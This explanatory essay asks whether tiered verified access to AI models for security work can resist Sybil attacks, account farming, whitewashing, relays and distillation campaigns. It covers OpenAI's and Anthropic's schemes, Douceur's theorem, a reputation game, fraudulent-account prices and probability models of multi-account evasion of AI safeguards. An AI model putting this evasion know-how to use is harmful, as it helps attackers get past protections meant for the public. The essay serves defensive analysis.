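# Can tiered user trust for AI model access resist reputation gaming and Sybil attacks?

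## How tiered access to AI models works

Under tiered access, an AI company gives some users a more capable model, or looser safeguards, than it gives the general public. Safeguards are the refusals, blocks and classifiers that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Classifiers are automated filters that flag dangerous requests or answers. Everyone starts at a default level, and users reach a higher level, called a trusted tier, by giving the company information about themselves, such as their passport, employer or professional record. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ran schemes of this kind for computer security work, where people need the same skill to find a flaw whether they plan to repair it or use it to break in.

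These schemes rest on the assumption that most people with bad intentions will fail to get in. An attacker can open hundreds of accounts, behave well for months to earn access they can abuse, or borrow, buy or steal the identity of someone who qualifies. How well a scheme resists these tactics depends on what the company accepts as evidence of trustworthiness and how much access a wrongly admitted user gets.

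### Why the text of a request is not enough

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system, and the wording could be identical. The request is dual-use because its harmfulness depends on who makes it and why. A safeguard based only on the request's text has to treat both people alike. Refusing denies the researcher a legitimate answer, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal. Allowing the answer gives it to the attacker too (an under-refusal). Attackers can exploit that leniency systematically through decomposition attacks, which split one plainly harmful request into a series of mundane ones.

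Interpreting the text better does not solve the problem. Models already consider what users say about themselves, but a user can easily invent a laboratory job. Wybitul proposes adding information that the company has checked outside the conversation, such as an ID document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

In Wybitul's framework, the company works with subject experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and attaches a check to each category. In the biology example, basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an ID check, and the question about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. A classifier examines the model's answers. If an answer falls into a category the user has not unlocked, the system can refuse and name the missing check. If the classifier is unsure, the system can allow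 the answer with extra logging and review. Refusal is the default for the whole grey zone, so it also applies to the fragments of a decomposition attack. Wybitul writes that attackers "would need legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting".

Wybitul did not test this framework, which he describes as "only a high-level proposal". When he wrote it, nobody had validated any of the three classifier designs he considers for sorting answers by risk category. He estimates that about 0.85% of queries would need verification if a company required it for every question touching on pathogens.

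The argument is stronger on convenience than on safety. If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users can only gain. Safety is preserved only if the checks are "strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries", which Wybitul assumes companies can achieve. If credentials are easy to get, replacing a refusal with a verified tier leaves the public less protected. Even stricter checks would reveal little about why someone is making a particular request, which was half of the original problem, because a certificate establishes only who they are and perhaps what they are qualified to do.

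### Defenders first

In computer security, trusted tiers not only spare honest users annoyance but also give the companies a way to avoid hindering defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The problem became concrete in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, an AI company (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident.

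Differential access answers this complaint by giving defenders a capability before attackers have it. OpenAI's October 2026 post, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, bases its case for differential access on a "defender's window", a limited period in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI has backed the idea by offering cyber defenders $1 billion in AI credits, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Google similarly gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

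This argument holds only until attackers can get comparable capability elsewhere, after which keeping them out of a trusted tier achieves little. Until then, it also weighs against strict vetting, because slow reviews delay the defenders the tier is meant to help. A company that takes the argument seriously will want to admit many people quickly, which is when mistakes in admission are most likely.

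### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched its scheme as a pilot in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April the company added tiers, which give users more powerful capabilities if they pass stronger verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which was then admitting only about 40 organisations to Mythos Preview, its most capable security model.

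OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access in place by 7 May. The default was GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer classifier refusals, for work such as triaging vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking that patches work. The third level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more skilled. OpenAI offered it in limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure for red teaming (simulating an attack with the owner's permission) and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points).

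Two of OpenAI's examples show how the access tiers differ. In the first, the default model refused to write a working demonstration of an already published software flaw and offered safer alternatives, while the model with trusted access wrote it. In the second, the model with trusted access refused to run that demonstration against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it on a test server. OpenAI said safeguards would still block credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a hidden foothold in a system), malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems, even for approved users.

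In August OpenAI rearranged the scheme under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Blue tier, which removed the system-level guardrails around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Red tier, which gave access to models trained specially for security work. OpenAI tested the models on a set of advanced requests, including exploit chains and authentication bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its guardrails on and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor.

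So Blue removed the outer filters but left the refusals trained into the model. The test covered only the hardest material, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with routine defence. On these requests, a Blue account gave an attacker barely more than an ordinary one, so the larger gain lay in Red access. Red had also become more permissive. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a tool for getting past a Mac's password-store prompts and decrypting browser cookies, which GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused to do. This is close to the credential theft on the May list of blocked activities.

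The gap between the tiers has since widened. Under the current rules on OpenAI's Daybreak help page, Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red does so on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue reduces refusals only for users whose organisation OpenAI has also approved for Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says a few may hold Red as an exception. A lone researcher with a valid passport can therefore no longer use the ordinary application to get fewer refusals from the company's strongest general models.

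Access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is now a further step above Red. It requires separate approval, and by default requests through the programming interface must come from approved networks. Riley notes that OpenAI rates the model Critical, the top cybersecurity level on the company's internal scale of dangerous capability. A wrongly approved customer could use it to attack widely used software. Shao reports that researchers using the model developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software underlying many servers, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

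An organisation applies by submitting a form and completing a business check run by the verification firm Persona. OpenAI then separately reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* warns applicants not to assume that being eligible for Blue makes them eligible for Red. Members may not resell access or use it to relay outsiders' requests.

### Anthropic: the Cyber Verification Program

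Until October 2026, Anthropic had a single level of verified access alongside a separate programme for vetted users, Project Glasswing. It then reorganised the arrangement into three tiers. The terms below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking and triaging vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person |
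| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request made with a stated malicious intent. Attackers can avoid the last restriction by not stating their intent.

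The evidence required rises steeply with the level of access. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access must provide at least one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these can instead provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report, work order or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and tells applicants that a LinkedIn profile or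 a screenshot usually won't be enough. For security controls, including background checks on staff, organisations attest that they have them, so this evidence depends on the signatory's honesty.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer networks, and must list the activities that Red Team Access would not allow. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Existing Glasswing members were vetted earlier and moved into this tier without new approval for the current models.

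An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also listed five grounds on which an organisation might not get access, but the current version omits them. The first two were that the applicant's main business might lie outside defence and that Anthropic might be unable to confirm who the organisation is and what it does. The third was the legal and political environment, including the risk that somebody diverts the capability or forces the organisation to hand over access. Fourth, Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on. The fifth was that higher tiers have higher requirements. The third and fourth grounds concern genuine, correctly identified applicants through whom access might reach someone else, a risk that identity checks do not address.

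The programme adjusts only cyber safeguards. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier, so a tester vetted by both the company and the US government is blocked from the same virology questions as anyone else. This fits Wybitul's scheme, in which each category of knowledge has its own check and a security certificate would not give access to information about viruses.

### Four kinds of evidence

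Both companies use four kinds of evidence. The first is proof of identity. Banks call this kind of verification a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes who a customer is, and sometimes what they do, before the bank serves them. People provide a photo ID and a selfie, and companies provide their legal name, address and registration number. Wybitul estimates that commercial ID verification costs under $2 per user and expects it to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators after an incident. That modest role fits what is known about how reliably such checks catch impostors.

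The second is vouching by an organisation. An outside body may vouch for the applicant, as when an accreditation scheme certifies a testing firm, or an organisation that already has access may vouch for its own people. Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, an administrator can add users without a new application, although in the upper two tiers only members of the team named in the application are eligible. On Anthropic's Team plans, every user gets access automatically. Anthropic has then checked the employer but left any checking of employees to the employer.

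The third kind is a record of behaviour. A credited vulnerability, or a bug bounty programme that has paid outside researchers for at least twelve months, shows that the applicant was active before applying, while a year-old business registration shows only that the applicant existed. The record continues after admission because both companies monitor use, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations.

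Payment matters least. Anthropic's programme is closed to free accounts, so every member has at least a billing relationship with Anthropic or a cloud provider. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. A company learns almost nothing about a subscriber from the fee, but each additional account costs money.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the review differently, into a policy on which uses should get access and a policy on which users are trustworthy. All four kinds of evidence are mainly about the user. To judge the use, companies rely largely on the applicant's own description and on monitoring after they grant access.

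### What each attack targets

Most of the attacks on such schemes are older than AI, and each goes after some kinds of evidence more than others.

| Attack | What happens | Evidence it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | One person or group controls many accounts that the system treats as separate users | Payment and proof of identity, if both are cheap to supply repeatedly; vouching, if the accounts can vouch for one another |
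| Account farming | Someone creates accounts in bulk, for their own use or for sale | Payment and proof of identity at sign-up |
| Identity laundering | Someone acts through an identity that is real or looks real but belongs to another | Proof of identity, and any record attached to that identity |
| Build-then-exploit attack | Someone behaves well until the company grants trust, then uses that trust to do harm | Record of behaviour |
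| Whitewashing | Someone drops an account with a bad record and starts again under a new one | Record of behaviour |
| Relay | A service forwards its customers' requests to the AI company through accounts the service controls | Proof of identity, since the company has checked the account holder and never sees the customer |
| Account takeover | Someone steals a legitimate user's account or access key and uses it | All four at once |

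In a vouching scheme, an attack edge is a link of trust from an honest user to an attacker's account, such as one created when an administrator adds a colleague who turns out to be a fraud. An attacker can easily create a thousand accounts that vouch for one another, but attack edges are harder to get because each requires deceiving or bribing a real person. The scheme's security therefore depends on how careful its honest members are.

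Attackers can also combine these methods. Account farming supplies the accounts for a Sybil attack or a relay, and whitewashing works only while new accounts are easy to get. Account takeover is somewhat different because the victim has already passed every admission check.

### Cheap volume and the single success

How much these attacks matter depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers want a large volume of cheap use so they can resell access, run fraud at scale, or distill the model, which means training a rival model on its answers. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Security* news page included a post about disrupting a "coordinated model-distillation campaign". Other attackers need only one harmful success, such as a working exploit against a hospital or a missing step in a biological protocol, and then have no further use for the account.

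Suppose an account costs an attacker *c* to obtain and earns them *v* before the company closes it. An attacker who runs *n* accounts makes *n*(*v* − *c*), so they lose money once *c* exceeds *v*. The company can bring this about by making accounts more expensive to obtain or by closing them sooner. It can tolerate a steady flow of bad accounts as long as they lose money for the attacker.

If an attacker needs only one success and each attempt independently passes the checks with probability *p*, the chance of getting through at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Against a check that stops 95% of impostors, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one admission. If each attempt costs *c*, the attacker should expect to spend *c*/*p* to be admitted once, or $4,000 at an illustrative $200 per attempt. That price might well deter a reseller of cheap access, but not someone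 planning a large extortion. The assumption of independence matters a good deal, because a company that recognises the same person behind successive applications can make the later ones much harder, while an attacker may learn from each rejection what to change. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to honest applicants but also gives attackers another attempt.

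The same control can therefore work well against one aim and hardly at all against the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists usage above the volume expected of a user as a warning sign. This helps detect resellers, whose business depends on volume, but may miss someone who asks only six questions. Anthropic's cap of 75 users on Red Team Access likewise limits how much access a corrupt firm could resell, but it doesn't stop a bad member of an approved team, who needs only one seat.

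## Why one person can hold many accounts, and what each account costs

Usage caps, bans and seat limits all apply to accounts, so they restrain only a person who has one account. A company has to use names, payment details and network addresses to infer how many people it is dealing with. An attacker who can open a second account cheaply gets a second usage allowance and a clean record after a ban.

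### Douceur's result

Computer scientists met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another with no company in charge. These networks protect themselves with redundancy, such as keeping a file on several machines, because the machines are unlikely to all fail or cheat together. That protection disappears if one machine is posing as several under different names. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that a network without a central authority can't prevent such posing except under conditions that no large network meets.

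In his model, participants communicate only by sending messages over a shared channel. Honest participants follow the rules and present one identity each. Dishonest ones may do anything their computing resources permit, including presenting several identities. Nobody can break the encryption, so nobody can forge someone else's identity. A real network would be harder to protect, because the model assumes that every message arrives within a bounded time and that nobody can jam the network.

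A participant can learn about a new identity from a trusted agency, from tests the participant runs, or from other participants. Douceur assumes there is no trusted agency and shows how the other two sources fail.

A participant can test for itself whether two identities are separate machines only by asking them to do something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Because the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, an attacker whose machine is ρ times as powerful as that computer can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). The participant must also test all the identities at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can solve a puzzle under one name, then reuse the same machine for the next name, without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for extracts from data that each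 identity promised to hold, but this ties up most of an honest participant's disk.

Relying on other participants to vouch for newcomers makes things worse. Suppose the network accepts any newcomer who has *q* existing members vouching for them. Once attackers hold *q* accepted identities, they can use those to vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can gain many identities if honest members run their tests at different times. The attacker divides the honest members into groups of *q* and shows each group a different identity to test and vouch for. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, this yields 100 accepted identities.

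A network could avoid all of these failures only if participants had nearly identical resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and accepting an identity required more vouchers than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unjustifiable as assumptions and unachievable in practice.

### The exception for a central authority

The theorem covers only systems in which no trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different participant. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Mohaisen and Kim (2013), describes central certification as potentially the only method that can eliminate Sybil attacks, and says that resource tests only limit the number of fake identities. Mohaisen and Kim add that the authority needs credentials to match against each user, which are often hard to obtain.

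An AI company is a central authority in this sense, because it issues every account itself. Unlike Douceur's participants, it can also keep a record of the evidence it has accepted. An attacker can reuse a computer as soon as it finishes a puzzle, but a company that has recorded a passport number can refuse the same passport a second time. So Douceur's result doesn't mean tiered access must fail, but the company has to find evidence that each person has only one of, or that costs a lot to get again.

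Companies often rely on someone else for that evidence. Douceur calls this implicit certification and gives the example of a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates addresses. He warned that a seemingly unrelated change to the mechanism a system relies on could undermine that system's security.

Phone numbers play a similar role for AI services. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that a new user can open an account and use ChatGPT without a phone number, but needs one to generate a first API key, the credential that lets software send requests to the model. OpenAI's *Phone verification* page also lists phone checks for its coding tool Codex in the desktop app. One number can verify at most three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. OpenAI can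 enforce that limit exactly, but it can't control how many numbers one person gets, so a person with ten numbers can verify thirty accounts.

### Cheap names and the distrust of newcomers

Extra accounts can also be useful one at a time, because a banned user can escape a bad record by switching to a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how this affects communities that rely on reputation in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. If anyone can freely return as a newcomer, a community that treats newcomers well also treats returning cheats well.

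Their model is a repeated game between strangers. In each period, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name.

Full cooperation is stable when names are permanent, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period. If new names are free, this punishment fails because a cheater can return under a different name. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating permanently after a single act of cheating. This works in theory, but one malicious player, or one who presses the wrong key, would then end cooperation for everyone.

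The arrangement that survives occasional mistakes is one Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate, while established players (veterans) sometimes cheat them. The size of the dues follows from the payoffs. Let *q* be the chance that a veteran cheats a newcomer, and ignore mistakes. In a large population:

- A newcomer meets a veteran with chance 1 − α and loses 2 whenever the veteran cheats, so the newcomer expects 1 − 2*q*(1 − α).
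- A veteran meets a newcomer with chance α and gains an extra 1 by cheating, so the veteran expects 1 + α*q*.
- The gap between them is *q*(2 − α). A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 at once, but pays that gap in the next period, if still in the game (which has chance 1 − α), by returning as a newcomer.

Cheating and returning therefore stops being profitable once *q*(1 − α)(2 − α) is at least 1. If a tenth of the players are new in each period (α = 0.1), veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer's expected payoff in the first period then falls from 1 to about −0.05. The average loss across all players is α/(2 − α), or about 5% of the payoff from full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where mistakes are rare but do occur.

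A restrictive default tier resembles these dues. The company can't tell a new user from a banned one who has come back, so it treats both with suspicion, and a student who asks a legitimate question about malware gets refused because of what other people have done. Dues deter cheating because the cheat has something to lose. A trusted user who misbehaves loses looser safeguards that took time and documents to get, but a banned default-tier user can open another account with the same access as before. That user loses only the price of the new account and any credit or history left on the old one.

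The game and tiered access also differ in who benefits. In the game, newcomers' dues go to veterans, so only part of their value is lost. When a model refuses an honest newcomer, no established user gets the answer instead. Friedman and Resnick note that schemes in which newcomers start with low-stakes interactions are less efficient for this reason. Tiered access looks more like one of those schemes, and the harm it prevents has to be large enough to justify the loss.

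The model also fits AI least well in how it treats harm. A cheat in the game gains 1 from each betrayal, and a small share of purely malicious players lowers everyone's average only slightly. With AI access, someone planning one serious attack may not care about using the service again, and the damage from that one use could outweigh everything the dues protect.

An entry fee would remove the need to distrust newcomers if it exceeded what a cheat gains by starting over under a new name, but people value money differently. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, losing a dollar matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy shuts out the poor. For an AI company, the wealthy player might be a rival laboratory or a criminal group, and the poor one a student or a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

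Their preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for that person in each community, using a cryptographic signature that prevents the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it has signed. Members can stay anonymous, but a banned member cannot get a second certified pseudonym in the same community. People may still join without such an identifier, but others will distrust them, much as an AI company gives unverified users only the default tier. The scheme still depends on the intermediary recognising a person who applies twice, as Douceur's central authority must also do.

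OpenAI applies a modest version of this idea to phone numbers. It releases a number for reuse 30 days after a consumer deletes an account, but not if OpenAI had disabled the account for breaking its rules. A banned user who has used up a number must then find another. Prost (2026) makes the general point in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that rate limits, and rules under which users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly, work only if identities cost something.

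### What twenty accounts achieve

The formula for repeated applications, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of at least one success for an attacker who has already gained access with *n* independent accounts. Here *p* is each account's chance of finishing a harmful task before the company catches it. If *p* is 0.05, a single account has a 5% chance of success, twenty accounts again give a 64% chance of at least one success, and forty-five give 90%.

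Better monitoring lowers *p*, but the attacker can compensate with more accounts. For small *p*, a 90% chance of at least one success takes roughly 2.3/*p* accounts. If the company cuts *p* from 5% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 2,300 accounts instead of 45. At 26 cents each, that raises the total cost from $12 to about $600. At that price, the attack remains affordable even if the company catches 99.9% of attempts, as long as each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others.

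That condition often fails. Suppose the attacker uses the accounts one after another, and each time the company catches one, there is a chance λ that it also recognises and closes all the rest. The attacker's chance of success is then *p*(1 − *x*^*n*)/(1 − *x*), where *x* = (1 − *p*)(1 − λ). For *p* = 0.05 this gives:

| Chance λ that one caught account leads to the rest | Success with 20 accounts | Success with unlimited accounts |
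|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 33% | 34% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Even weak linking caps what an attacker can gain by adding accounts. At λ = 10%, an attacker with twenty accounts is already close to that cap, and the next thousand would add one or two percentage points. A company with limited resources may therefore gain more from recognising accounts that belong together than from catching each one slightly more often. The table assumes that the attacker waits for each result before trying again. If the attacker uses all twenty accounts at once, some attempts may finish before the company catches any account, and linking can't stop those attempts.

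Attempts can also depend on one another for reasons other than linking. If *p* is 5% because the safeguards miss one method in twenty and catch the others every time, then twenty accounts using the same method do no better than one. An attacker would have to vary the method, which takes skill as well as accounts. In a decomposition attack, where the task is split across several accounts, every piece may escape notice. The formula then understates the danger because it treats every account as a separate attempt at the whole task.

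### The price of an account

The best early measurement of account prices comes from *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013). With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months in 2012 and 2013. They paid between 1 and 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents. Merchants filled 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days. Some sold "pre-aged" accounts that were already months old, because Twitter was slower to disable older accounts on weak evidence.

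To get past the usual obstacles to automatic registration, the merchants paid services to solve CAPTCHAs, used fraudulent email addresses, and registered 79% of the accounts from different IP addresses, probably on hijacked computers. None of this raised prices much, and no merchant the researchers followed over a long period raised its price by more than 3 cents.

Phone verification made more difference to the price. In the advertisements that Thomas and colleagues collected, Facebook accounts cost $0.10 without phone verification and between $0.45 and $1.50 with it. Phone-verified Google accounts cost between $0.03 and $0.50. The researchers had permission to buy only from the underground market for Twitter accounts, so they could not check whether the Facebook and Google accounts worked.

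They then built a classifier from the patterns they found in registrations, and Twitter used it to disable 95% of the accounts these merchants had registered, several million in all. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they were delivered. The advertised price barely moved, but a buyer who pays 4 cents for an account with a one-in-ten chance of working pays an average of 40 cents for each working account. The useful measure for a defender is therefore the price per working account, which a price list alone doesn't show.

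More recent prices come from the market for phone verification. A buyer pays for one text message, sent to a number the seller controls, and uses the code in it to register an account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Anton Dek, introduced a daily index of these prices covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The index uses data from the largest sellers the researchers could find and weights average prices by the number of verifications on offer.

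| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter account, 2012–13 (median) | $0.04 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Facebook account with phone check, 2012–13 (advertised) | $0.45–1.50 | Thomas and colleagues |
| Phone check with a Russian number, 2024–25 (average) | $0.08 | *Mapping the online manipulation economy* |
| Phone check with a UK number, 2024–25 (average) | $0.10 | *Mapping the online manipulation economy* |
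| Phone check with a US number, 2024–25 (average) | $0.26 | *Mapping the online manipulation economy* |
| Phone check with a Japanese number, 2024–25 (average) | $4.93 | *Mapping the online manipulation economy* |

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. Those rules protect a platform only if the number's country matters there. WhatsApp users can see each other's numbers, so buyers who want to influence an election through it need local ones, and its prices rose by an average of 15% in the month before national elections. Facebook doesn't show the number, so an account registered cheaply in one country works just as well in another, and the researchers found no link between its prices and elections. An AI service that accepts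 numbers from every country is in the same position as Facebook, so buyers can get accounts on it at close to the world's lowest price.

Prices also stay low because sellers reuse their equipment. Dek says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a seller recovers its cost from the popular ones and sells verifications for the rest for almost nothing. Douceur found the same weakness in tests held one after another. Each platform checks that somebody controls a phone number, but the seller can then use the same number to pass the next platform's check.

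When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Virtual numbers account for much of the difference, since platforms can often recognise them, while a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like a normal customer's. At the average US price of 26 cents, a verified account would cost $1.24 with a 21% success rate and 29 cents with a 90% rate. A platform that blocks virtual numbers can therefore make verification several times as expensive, although it still costs very little.

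The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer verifications, but the per-platform prices the university published are for social networks, shops and messaging apps. If a purchased number can verify three OpenAI accounts, a seller could in principle spread the number's cost over all three.

### Fake accounts at AI companies

In the largest documented case, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. At the average US price, one phone verification for each account would have cost about $6,200 in total.

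The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, but the campaigns varied considerably. MiniMax made more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million, and DeepSeek about 150,000. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it averaged thousands of exchanges per account. A usage cap strict enough to stop the average account might also have affected busy legitimate customers.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the operators replaced it. This whitewashing fits Friedman and Resnick's reasoning, because each replacement began with the same access as the account it replaced.

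Anthropic's report also shows that such accounts can be closely linked. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic with coordinated timing, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Keeping accounts separate requires different payment methods, connections and habits of use, all of which take money or effort. An attacker can pass a phone check for 26 cents, but an account that the company cannot connect to the attacker's others costs more, and nobody has published how much.

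The case is weaker evidence about how well Anthropic's defences worked. The company's count excludes any accounts it missed, and it did not publish how many sign-ups it had turned away. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but the three campaigns together had already collected millions of answers. Anthropic also had a political interest, since it used the report to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

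The US government soon made the same accusation. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum, identified as NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). The memo names no company behind the campaigns (Defense One, 2026). Its figure is of the same order of magnitude as the one Anthropic published two months earlier and may partly reflect the same accounts, so it is risky to count it as a second measurement. According to Lawfare, Google had also reported a distillation attack involving 100,000 queries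 to its Gemini model, which is under 1% of the volume Anthropic described.

Other fraudsters sign up for the free credit. *Free tokens for sale*, from Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined a market in which resellers offer AI access at 70–90% below subscription prices. One reseller said that it pooled accounts carrying bonus credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers, and charged 5–15% of the official price for using them. Each $100 of credit therefore brings in $5 to $15. An account is profitable if it costs less than that to create, and a phone check costs only a few cents. A configuration mistake revealed that the reseller had 881 users, 872 of them active.

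Okta also found more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service that offered a free trial, many of them using disposable email addresses. It does not report how many succeeded. The attempts came from only 251 internet addresses, or about 420 per address, and that sort of repetition makes accounts easy to link. Okta's two publications give different periods for these figures. The technical report dates the logs from June 2023 to July 2026, whereas *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes the same figures as coming from a single month in 2026. The attempts would average around 90 a day over three years, which a small service might hardly notice, but about 3,500 a day over a single month.

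Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a cryptographic credential held on the user's device, and reports that it has not yet seen one used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may not have needed passkeys when so many services don't require them. Okta acknowledges that a passkey will not stop a determined person from creating an account, but it would make creating thousands more expensive.

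### From ordinary accounts to trusted ones

Nearly all of these figures are for accounts that anyone can open. Applicants to a trusted tier must provide evidence that a SIM farm can't supply, such as the photo ID that Anthropic requires of individuals even at its lowest tier. The price of a text message is a tiny part of what it takes to fake such an application, so scaling up the 26-cent figure wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of the cost.

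The company also learns much more about each applicant, including names, addresses, registration numbers and testers' certificates. These details make it easier to notice that two applications come from the same people, which raises λ as well as the cost of each attempt. Someone who wants twenty independent trusted accounts needs twenty sets of documents with no visible connection between them. This should make a trusted tier considerably stronger than the default one against bulk abuse such as distillation.

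A trusted account is worth more, though. In OpenAI's August tests, the ordinary model answered 1.5% of advanced security requests, compared with 95% under trusted access. If every request were an independent draw, an attacker could reach the same 95% chance with about 200 tries at the ordinary model. In practice, a model tends to refuse the same request for the same reason each time, so repetition helps far less. Cheap accounts are therefore a good substitute for trusted access only when the default safeguards fail occasionally and at random. When the safeguards consistently block a kind of task, an attacker has reason to pay for a trusted account, and one may be enough.

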